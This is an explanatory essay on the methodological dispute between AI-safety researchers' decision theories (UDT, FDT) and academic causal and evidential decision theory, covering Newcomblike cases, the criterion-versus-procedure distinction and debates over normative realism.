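# Methodological divides between AI-safety decision theorists and academic philosophers

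## The two communities, their theories and their standard cases

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have long worked on it, and AI-safety researchers joined them in about 2008. These researchers have produced their own theories, which hardly any academic philosophers accept. The dispute is partly about what to do in particular cases, but a good deal of it is about method, meaning what a decision theory is a theory of and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

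The academic decision theorists are university philosophers who study rational choice and publish mainly in journals. The AI-safety decision theorists are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, together with writers on the discussion site LessWrong and people in nearby groups. They took up decision theory because of AI. Members of both communities disagree among themselves about much of the subject.

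### Expected utility

Both groups start from the same idea. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The agent may want money, or other people's happiness, or anything else; dollars merely stand in for utility in most of the examples. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

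EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, P(o if a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does a, and Σ means adding up the products for all the outcomes. A rational agent picks an act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the "if" matters with the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores that studying makes him more likely to pass. The probabilities in the average have to depend on the act. But an act can either cause an outcome or be a sign of it, and for a long time nobody had much reason to distinguish the two.

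### Newcomb's problem and the philosophers

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since gone away. Should the agent take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing")?

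Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out in 1965, reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The rational act is the one that gives the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The term P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, or P(o and a) divided by P(a). It measures how strongly the agent would expect the outcome on learning that she does a. In Newcomb's problem, to learn that one takes a single box is excellent news:

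One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, and with these prizes she would do so as long as the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05 percent.

Many philosophers thought that this calculation mistook a sign for a cause. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional: how likely is it that, if I were to take one box, I would find the million? Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981), worked the proposal out and separated the two theories that have dominated the field since. Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon gave versions that manage without such conditionals. The result is causal decision theory (CDT), on which the rational act is the one whose causal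 effects have the highest expected utility. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes it in Lewis's way:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a and K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is the agent's probability for that account, and U(a and K) is the utility of doing a if the account is true. The formula sums over all the K's. Unlike EDT's formula, it uses the same P(K) whichever act the agent is weighing.

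For Newcomb's problem the hypotheses come down to two, that the box is full and that it is empty. Call the probability that it is full p. Then:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p and whatever the box contains. Philosophers call an act that does better in every state of the world "dominant". Nozick had presented his puzzle as a conflict between choosing the dominant act and maximizing expected utility. The causal formula removes the conflict, but agents who follow it predictably leave with $1,000.

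James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) gave the theory its fullest defense. It includes a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Joyce's theorem fits either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

### The AI-safety researchers

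Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to found the institute now called MIRI, pointed out in a blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), that even causal decision theorists would bind themselves to one-box if they could do so before the predictor looked. A machine that can rewrite its own code can easily do this. If its builders give it CDT and it foresees a Newcomb problem, it will rewrite itself into a one-boxer. Yudkowsky wanted to know what sort of agent such a machine would become if it expected problems of this kind without knowing their details. He also put forward the slogan "Rational agents should WIN," which his readers have repeated ever since.

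He said he had a theory to match but that writing it up would take a small book. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, he started LessWrong in February 2009, and the site became the main place where people discussed such theories. In August another contributor, Wei Dai, remarked in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) that there was little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's theory soon and offered his own synthesis of the forum's ideas.

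Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and observations, and it must return an output, Y. The universe, considered as one large program, contains places where S runs on X, and perhaps places where some other program computes the same thing. Choosing Y determines what happens in all of these places. The algorithm should therefore return the output that makes the whole program run as it prefers. Dai revised the proposal in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a policy, a rule assigning an action to every observation it might make.

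The revised view is updateless decision theory (UDT), according to which an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it as an algorithm. Before receiving any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible policy and keeps the best one. When an observation arrives, the agent performs the action that the policy assigns to it, rather than revising its probabilities and recalculating.

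Counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, shows what this commits the agent to. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), assuming the predictor makes no mistakes. Followers of UDT pay, while followers of CDT and EDT refuse, although, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page, they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

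*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) treats the decision-maker as a computation that may be running in more than one place. MIRI's researchers went on developing the idea, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) argues that people who mean to build highly capable machines need an exact account of what the best decision is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents the version that philosophers have discussed most, functional decision theory (FDT), and compares it at length with its two academic rivals.

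On FDT, one should ask which output of one's decision function, wherever it is computed, would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048, will both show 7336. Neither affects the other, and yet it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different correct answer while the other stays the same. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence": two physical systems depend subjunctively on a function when both compute it. A good predictor, on this view, is like the second calculator. She has worked out what the agent's reasoning will produce, so an agent who imagines reasoning to a different conclusion should imagine a different prediction too. The formula is:

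EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

As before, o is an outcome and U(o) its utility. P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and G for a diagram of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function when it receives those three things. The symbol "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It is an instruction to set one item in the diagram to a chosen value, let the change spread to whatever depends on that item, and leave everything else alone. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT in the same notation, with "do" applied to the agent's physical act. FDT applies it further back, to the output of the function, and so the change reaches the prediction as well as the act. In Newcomb's problem this yields $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as EDT. (For EDT the paper prints $999,000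 in place of $990,000, which is a slip.)

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires supposing that a function's output on a given input had been different. That output is a mathematical fact, so the supposition could not have been true. Philosophers call conditionals with such impossible suppositions counterpossibles, and have no agreed account of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not explain how to draw the diagram G, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

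MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes the three theories by the correlations they count. For CDT, only what the agent causes matters. For EDT, every correlation between the act and a good outcome matters. For FDT, the non-causal correlations that run through the agent's algorithm also matter. The theories therefore give different advice only where something correlates with the act without being its effect, and they agree in ordinary cases such as the student's exam.

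### The other cases

Problems of this kind are called "Newcomblike" in the literature, and most of the arguments between the two groups rely on a handful of them.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and a psychological duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other nothing. As Lewis pointed out in 1979, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. A follower of CDT defects because defecting earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates, and a follower of FDT does so because the same function determines both choices.

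The transparent Newcomb problem differs from the standard one only in that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both boxes full, EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does, because the agent already knows that the million is there and her choice can give no further evidence about it. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and taking one yields $1,000,000. A follower of FDT still takes one. She sets aside the fact that she can see the million and compares what would follow if her decision procedure, when shown a full box, answered "one box" or "two boxes". If the answer is "one box", she will probably see a full box, and her expected winnings are about $990,000. If it is "two boxes", she will probably see an empty one, and her expected winnings are about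 $11,000.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position. He is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he pays her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT would see nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves him in the desert. A hitchhiker who follows FDT would pay, so she usually gives him the ride.

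In another case with the same structure, a blackmailer holds a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the demand arrives, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so followers of CDT and EDT pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because someone whose decision procedure leads them to refuse seldom receives such demands. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the right choice depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly threatens people who would refuse. If she does so 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. Above 0.1 percent, the same reasoning favors paying.

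The smoking lesion is a case against EDT. In this hypothetical, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does not cause it. If smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs can match those of Newcomb's problem exactly, and a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that they will get cancer. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke, the latter because the lesion performs no computation and does not depend on anyone's decision function. Skyrms's original 1980 version was mainly about cholesterol and Eggs Benedict.

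The smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker can feel her own craving and learns from it all she needs to know about the lesion, so lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. They prefer XOR blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein to which this reply does not apply. A householder has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the money, since nothing the householder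 does about the letter affects the termites.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
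| Blackmail by a predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Two entries depend on assumptions. Dai leaves the estimate of an output's consequences to a "mathematical intuition" that he does not specify, so UDT favors smoking only if that intuition treats the lesion as independent of the agent's policy. FDT favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor uses something like a model of the agent's reasoning. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She could still do better than chance, but on the natural reading of FDT her predictions are only statistically correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent should take both boxes.

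FDT and UDT agree on every case in the table, as their similarity would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT, like UDT, chooses among policies, though this makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

### The disagreement

This dispute goes beyond the old quarrel between one-boxers and two-boxers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which reports a poll of professional philosophers, shows that 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favored two boxes and 21 percent favored one. Among 1,071 philosophers of all specialties, the figures were 39 and 31 percent. FDT lacks the standing that one-boxing has in universities as a respectable minority position. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog says that "literally zero" academic decision theorists accept FDT. He had first counted one,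 Ben Levinstein, who has written a paper with Soares, but then learned that Levinstein does not hold the view. This is an opponent's informal tally, but MacAskill also says that many people in the community around LessWrong take FDT and its relatives very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

The middle rows of the table help to explain why. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the hitchhiker's case and blackmail by a predictor, CDT and EDT recommend the same choice, and FDT recommends a different one. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, a philosopher who defends one-boxing on evidential grounds has no more reason than a two-boxer to leave the visible $1,000.

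Each side also thinks that the other has missed the point. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) granted that one-boxers end up with the money and two-boxers do not, but he answered that the riches were reserved for the irrational and that the two-boxers never had a million to take. Yudkowsky thinks this redefines winning as conformity to a favored ritual of thought. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, is equally baffled by Yudkowsky's side. His *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a victim who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. To the reply that people who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed, Schwarz responds, "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed." Yudkowsky and Soares think it is relevant because the blackmailer acted on a prediction of the victim's decision, and people who would pay are the ones who can expect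 to be blackmailed.

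## A norm for rational choice or a procedure to build

Schwarz and Yudkowsky may be addressing different questions. Schwarz asks what the victim should do now, while Yudkowsky also asks what kind of reasoner it is advantageous to be. Several people who know both literatures think this difference explains much of their disagreement, and they describe it with a distinction borrowed from moral philosophy.

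### Standards and procedures

A criterion of rightness is a condition that an act must meet to count as rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm by which an agent actually chooses. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The standard for winning is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thought only about that would play badly. Good players rely on rules that help them win but don't define a win, such as not bringing the queen out too early or valuing a rook above a bishop.

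The same goes for ethics. An act utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. This does not mean that people should calculate totals. They may produce more well-being by rarely lying and by being kind to their friends. Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could in principle meet its criterion every time. MacAskill adds that learning the theory might make some people worse at meeting it, for instance because they start to seem as if they merely use others, which makes it harder for them to do good.

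Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the distinction to causal decision theory in an online exchange in November 2019. His opponent was Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI. Garfinkel proposed two labels:

- R_CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is the procedure of taking only those acts that are rational according to R_CDT.

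Only R_CDT can be true or false; P_CDT is a procedure that an agent can run, with good or bad results. Garfinkel's impression was that philosophers mostly use "CDT" to mean R_CDT and that AI-safety researchers mostly use it to mean P_CDT. He said that talk of an agent "using" CDT sounds to a philosopher like talk of using deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties.

Someone who accepts R_CDT can have reason not to build a machine that runs P_CDT, because building a machine is itself an act to which R_CDT applies. Suppose an engineer is building a machine to face Newcomb's problem on her behalf, and the predictor will inspect the finished machine before filling the opaque box. The machine's design then affects what goes into the box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a machine that runs P_CDT will take both boxes and win $11,000 on average, while a machine that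 takes one box will win $990,000. According to R_CDT, the engineer should therefore build the one-boxing machine. She can consistently believe that the machine acts irrationally whenever it leaves the $1,000 behind and that she was rational to build it.

Another of Garfinkel's cases separates the two even more sharply. A person who is about to meet a perfect predictor can have brain surgery that will make him take one box. Under R_CDT, the surgery is rational because it causes the million to be there, but taking one box afterwards is not rational because it causes him to lose $1,000. Declining the surgery is not rational either, so no available sequence of acts is rational under R_CDT at every step. This would be a serious defect in a set of instructions, but it is less clearly a defect in a standard, which may be right even if nobody can meet it at every step.

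Showing that agents who run P_CDT end up poor therefore does not refute R_CDT. The argument needs another premise, for example that a correct criterion never makes it rational to adopt a procedure that violates it. Defenders of CDT can reject this demand for self-endorsement.

### Different questions

Garfinkel argued that the two groups are mostly answering different questions. Academic decision theorists ask what makes a decision rational, while AI-safety researchers ask what sort of algorithm it would be rational to build into an AI. He was responding to Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, who had wondered whether skeptics about updateless theories would really refuse to build a CDT agent. Garfinkel said that he was such a skeptic and would not build an AI that consistently acted as CDT recommends. Nor would the few other people he knew who favored CDT, though he admitted that this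 was a small sample. He concluded that because the rival criteria usually agree about what to build, people working on AI safety have little need to study the academic debate over which criterion is correct.

In his view, the trouble starts when AI-safety writers switch between the two questions without saying so. He pointed out that the FDT paper presents itself as a contribution to the study of normative principles, so philosophers naturally read it as proposing a criterion and criticize it as one.

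MacAskill had reached a similar view two months earlier. He collected passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares explain why FDT is better, and found that they measure success in several ways. They sometimes compare the earnings of agents who follow each theory. Elsewhere they imagine an agent who faces the same dilemma repeatedly, or one who accepts a loss in the world she actually sees for the sake of worlds in which she would have seen something else. He could not tell whether FDT was supposed to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures. He thought they were most often asking which theory would give an agent who ran it the most utility over a lifetime. Because that is a question about procedures, he argued, FDT would then be "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and it would be odd to write a whole paper treating the three as rivals.

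MacAskill went on to argue that FDT would not be the best decision procedure either. No human brain could carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT from moment to moment, and he says he is glad that he runs none of them. The best procedure for a real agent would be a collection of rules of thumb that take little computation. Which rules were best would depend on the agent's computing power and surroundings. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, one would want a child to follow almost anything else. He expects the best procedure to program into an AI to be far messier than any of the three theories.

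This is a good objection to FDT as a piece of engineering. But Bensinger denied that MIRI's researchers had meant it that way. He said they were mainly interested in the criterion, and in general truths about good reasoning more than in any particular algorithm. He said they called the theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it is about which outputs an agent produces, however it produces them. An FDT agent can cooperate with another agent whose responses match FDT's in the situation at hand, even if the other agent computes them quite differently.

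Garfinkel formulated a criterion for the AI-safety side, called R_UDT, that would suit this reading. Under R_UDT, an act is rational only if the best decision procedure would have chosen it. The best procedure is the one with the highest expected value for an agent who sticks to it all her life. R_UDT thus judges procedures directly and acts indirectly, which MacAskill notes a theory can do. The philosopher Brad Hooker, for instance, judges sets of moral rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules.

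R_UDT and R_CDT conflict about whether the same act is rational. When the agent in the transparent Newcomb problem sees the million, R_CDT implies that it is irrational to leave the $1,000, while R_UDT implies that it is irrational to take it. Garfinkel accepted that the two conflict, and said that if AI-safety researchers are claiming that R_UDT is true, they have departed a long way from mainstream academic opinion, and academic decision theorists should care a lot whether they are right. His diagnosis therefore explains a good deal of misunderstanding, but a dispute remains after everyone has said which question they are answering.

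The two groups also divide less neatly than the diagnosis suggests. Bensinger observed that philosophers propose procedures too. In the case called Death in Damascus, whichever option the agent settles on gives her evidence that the other would have been better, so the standard formula leaves it unclear what she should do. Joyce and another philosopher, Frank Arntzenius, responded with step-by-step accounts of how she should deliberate. In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson says that decision theory aims to describe how a certain kind of idealized decider decides, rather than how people should decide. He thinks such descriptions help explain real-world behavior. He adds that people should not try to imitate these deciders, since much of what the deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us.

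On the other side, Wei Dai has mainly philosophical reasons for studying decision theory, even though he introduced UDT by asking readers to imagine being an AI's source code. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he doubts that human researchers will settle the subject in the foreseeable future. He still hopes to learn about the nature of rationality, normativity and philosophy itself, to put human rationality on firmer foundations, and to make progress on related puzzles such as free will. He also wants to understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems fail. He does not expect the research to certify any AI as free of such flaws, because nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in decision theory and a proposed definition might itself be flawed. An AI would therefore have to find and correct its own mistakes.

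One reader of Dai's post objected that a method for finding the right decision theory would amount to having the theory. Dai agreed but thought it easier to look for the method first, just as someone who has to factor a large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to start factoring by hand. His goals have at least as much in common with academic philosophy as with programming. Bensinger said something similar about MIRI. He said it worried that the strange behavior of CDT and EDT in certain cases showed that people did not yet understand what good decision-making is, and had never worried that somebody would mistakenly install CDT in an AI.

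The proposal to treat the two questions as separate lines of work is older than the 2019 exchange. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the program of a workshop in Cambridge, includes an abstract by Ramana Kumar for a talk called "New Work for Decision Theorists". Kumar was presenting joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a graduate student in philosophy. They distinguish two projects:

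- (a) discovering the norms that govern instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve one's ends;
- (b) working out which decision procedures to install in AIs, in institutions and, where possible, in ourselves.

Kumar and Kokotajlo think CDT and EDT, the two most popular answers to (a), are clearly not good answers to (b). Garfinkel's position is similar, but their advice is nearly the opposite of his. Garfinkel saw little reason for AI-safety researchers to follow the academic debate. Kumar set out to argue that project (b) exists, is important and is one decision theorists can contribute to, and he suggested that some of them may have been working on it all along.

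Institutions are a useful example because they take the question out of science fiction. A government that wants to discourage kidnapping may adopt a policy of never paying ransoms. An official who thinks it would be rational to pay in the case she is handling can still think the government was wise to deny her the power to do so.

### Different words

In an interview for the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, then an AI-safety researcher at OpenAI, said he thinks much of the dispute is about how to use words like "right" and which questions people find interesting. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) relegated the discussion of decision theory to an outtake, and Wiblin, the interviewer, called it more or less a train wreck. The relevant part, transcribed in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*,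 is clearer than that suggests.

Christiano separates two disagreements. The first, between causal and evidential reasoning, exists within both communities. Philosophers lean toward causal decision theory (CDT) but aren't unanimous, and he counts Yudkowsky on the causal side. The second is about updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best in advance. He says that only this second disagreement really separates the communities, and that it is largely semantic. People building an AI want to know how decisions work so they can write the answer into a machine. He thinks that once the question is that specific, nearly everyone agrees the machine should be more or less updateless, since causal decision theorists can see that a CDT machine would have bad consequences. Most of them would even agree that they themselves should stop doing what is "right", in their sense of the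 word, if they could.

There is less agreement about what to build than Christiano supposed. In a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen said he was more than 99 percent confident that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would turn out well even if it started with CDT, because he would also trust whatever it changed itself into. Yudkowsky allowed that a CDT machine might be adequate for a limited task, as long as it could not freely rewrite itself. But neither recommended CDT as the permanent theory of a powerful, wide-ranging machine. Cohen expected his machine to change itself into something else, and Yudkowsky's would keep CDT but reason only about a narrow range of things.

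It is harder to tell whether R_CDT and R_UDT ever recommend building different machines. Garfinkel first said this was not obvious, since both favor a machine that takes one box even in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Later in the exchange he became less sure. He suspected that the two might recommend different machines in cases where agents with no causal contact could cooperate.

A small change to the engineer's situation makes R_CDT and R_UDT conflict. Suppose the predictor never sees the machine. Last week she studied the engineer, predicted with 99 percent accuracy which kind of machine the engineer would build, and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected a one-boxer. The engineer starts work today, and nothing she builds can affect what is in the box. Whatever it contains, a two-boxer will bring home $1,000 more than a one-boxer, so by R_CDT she should build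 the two-boxer. Under R_UDT, she considers which procedure would have served her best over her whole life, including the week when the predictor was studying her. A procedure that leads her to build a one-boxer has an expected value of $990,000, and one that leads her to build a two-boxer has an expected value of $11,000, so by R_UDT she should build the one-boxer. The criteria agreed in the earlier version only because the predictor looked at the machine after the engineer had built it. When the prediction comes first, the engineer is in Newcomb's problem herself, with two designs in place of the two ways of taking the boxes.

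The disagreement may not return often in practice, since few people predict a machine's design before it exists. In a more realistic case, two engineers who think very much alike each build a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma against the other's. If one engineer built both machines, she could follow R_CDT and make them cooperate, because she would be causing both to do so. Two separate engineers who follow R_CDT will each build a defector, unless the machines can inspect each other or the engineers can make a binding agreement. Engineers who use FDT-style reasoning will build cooperators, because they regard their two decisions as outputs of the same function. Christiano's claim of agreement therefore holds for the common cases but fails in some that could matter.

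His claim that the dispute is about language has a similar limit. Suppose two hitchhikers have reached the city. Both wish they were people who pay, because such people get rescued, and they agree about every fact of the case. If both turned themselves into such people beforehand, both pay, and they differ only in whether they call the payment rational. That difference is verbal, or nearly so. But if neither has made any commitment and each is now deciding what to do, the one who accepts R_CDT keeps his $1,000 and the one who accepts R_UDT hands it over.

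Christiano allows that some disagreements may be substantive. He is open to the possibility that, when he seems to be standing at the cash machine, he is a figure in the mind of the driver, who is imagining what he would do. Someone who takes this possibility seriously has an ordinary reason to pay, and whether to take it seriously is a question about minds rather than words. Christiano's practical advice doesn't depend on this possibility. He suggests weighing the direct consequences of a choice together with the consequences of other people having believed that one would make it. For example, revealing a secret might do some good, but a person known for revealing secrets would never have been told it.

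In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied (2026) tries to settle the matter by changing the vocabulary. Schmied suggests that the puzzling recommendations come from a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, and that forcing them into a theory of rational choice makes them look absurd. A philosopher could accept much of this without giving up CDT. A commenter on Schmied's post disagreed, arguing that settling what "rational" means matters more than making the recommendations palatable, because rationality is a central part of what it is for anything to be right. The commenter also thought it too early to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

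In another discussion, a reader named Kenny gave Schmied the reply that many philosophers would give: the rational algorithm to choose does not output the rational act, as is familiar from the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied answered that supporters of FDT and UDT make the much stranger claim that the act that looks irrational on the spot is correct. He agrees with them but thinks they have not explained why. In *Decision theory and metaphysics* he argues that their full view makes sense only with metaphysical commitments, which he defends. If he is right, changing the vocabulary can make the recommendations acceptable to more people but leaves the original claim undefended.

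### Brains and machines

Bensinger himself thinks the two communities give different answers to the same question. He argued that a good decision is good for the same reasons whether an AI or a brain makes it. He compared this to arithmetic, where people and calculators use different methods to add but the correct sum is the same for both. He also saw no deep difference between a person who builds an AI to solve a problem, an AI that builds another AI, and a person who improves her own habits of thought. In each case, a reasoner hands decisions to a later one.

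He added that AI-safety writers do make claims about how humans should act. If someone tomorrow invented a way to copy human minds into computers, it would be easy to put a defender of CDT into a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of himself. If he followed CDT, he would defect and lose a great deal.

Garfinkel replied that he agreed about brains and machines but had meant a different distinction, between a claim about what is rational and a process for making decisions. That distinction applies to people as much as to AIs. The arithmetic example supports him. The same standard makes 7336 the right answer to 6288 + 1048 for everyone, but many procedures reach that answer, including long addition on paper and the circuits of a calculator, and the best one depends on who is calculating. Similarly, a person who accepts R_CDT can apply it to both herself and her machine, and still install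 some other procedure in the machine.

Bensinger's argument works better against the idea that the two groups can leave each other alone. If the same standard applies to every kind of agent, then philosophers who defend R_CDT are committed to a view about each act of an AI, and AI-safety researchers who defend R_UDT are committed to a view about people in cities who owe money to drivers. He also replied to Christiano that even if the dispute turned out to be verbal, analytic philosophers would have no reason to stay out of it, because showing that an argument is merely verbal is one of their traditional jobs.

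### Is any decision theory correct?

R_CDT and R_UDT are both claims about what agents ought to do. In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) asks what happens to the debate between them if there are no facts about what agents ought to do. Normative realism is roughly the view that there are things people should do or believe, and anti-realism is the view that there are not. Some anti-realists, called error theorists, hold that every claim about what someone should do is false. Others, called non-cognitivists, hold that such sentences are neither true nor false. On a simple version of their view, saying "you should take one box" is a sort of cheer for taking one box.

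Garfinkel notes that people in the community around LessWrong often call themselves anti-realists, yet the same community has produced papers arguing that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that FDT is better. If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. He compares the situation to an atheist eagerly following a debate among theologians about which god is the true one. He also finds an anti-realist attitude in Yudkowsky's early writing, where it seems to make sense to ask whether one-boxers leave with more money, but not to ask the further question of whether one-boxing is reasonable. Garfinkel takes normative decision theory to be about that further question.

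He has reservations about calling himself a realist. He finds it mysterious what the property of being something one should do could consist in, and why anyone's intuitions about it would be reliable. But he thinks that if people really gave up on facts about what one should do, they would have little left to do except express attitudes to one another. He adds that anti-realism undermines itself, because if it is true, it cannot be true that anyone should believe it. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a view can be true even if nobody is obliged to believe it.

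A commenter called ESRogs replied that people want a criterion of rightness to have several attractive properties, and that no single criterion has them all. He suggested that the case might be like voting, where the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for ranking candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He asked what remains to disagree about once everyone agrees that CDT never recommends a sure loss and that UDT is better as a general policy. Garfinkel answered that when people find that two supposed properties of a thing are incompatible, they usually give up one of the properties and still believe in the thing. Someone who has called a politician both incompetent and a successful schemer will drop one of the charges, not conclude that the politician does not exist. ESRogs was not persuaded, and he seems to have the stronger argument, because there is independent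 evidence that the politician exists, while the evidence for a single correct criterion consists largely of the intuitions that turned out to conflict. "Normativity" may be a name for a mix of overlapping things that do not always coincide.

Bensinger thought one decision theory could be better than another without any mysterious facts about rationality. He argued that human brains did not evolve to detect what is rational in itself, so the facts that make a theory better must be more familiar ones, such as what people value and what helps them get it. Garfinkel's main reason for preferring R_CDT is the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. Bensinger asked what gives this principle its authority, and was willing to accept that nobody knows yet. He doubted that people value following it for its own sake enough to outweigh everything else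 they care about, and he thought it plainly false that following it helps them get more of the other things they want.

On Bensinger's account, saying that FDT is correct amounts to saying that it gives agents more of what they value. An anti-realist can accept this as the subject of the debate, but the disagreement then becomes one about what counts as "more". Garfinkel pointed out that CDT, EDT and FDT each have their own way of calculating what an agent can expect to gain, so an argument that assumes one of them assumes its conclusion.

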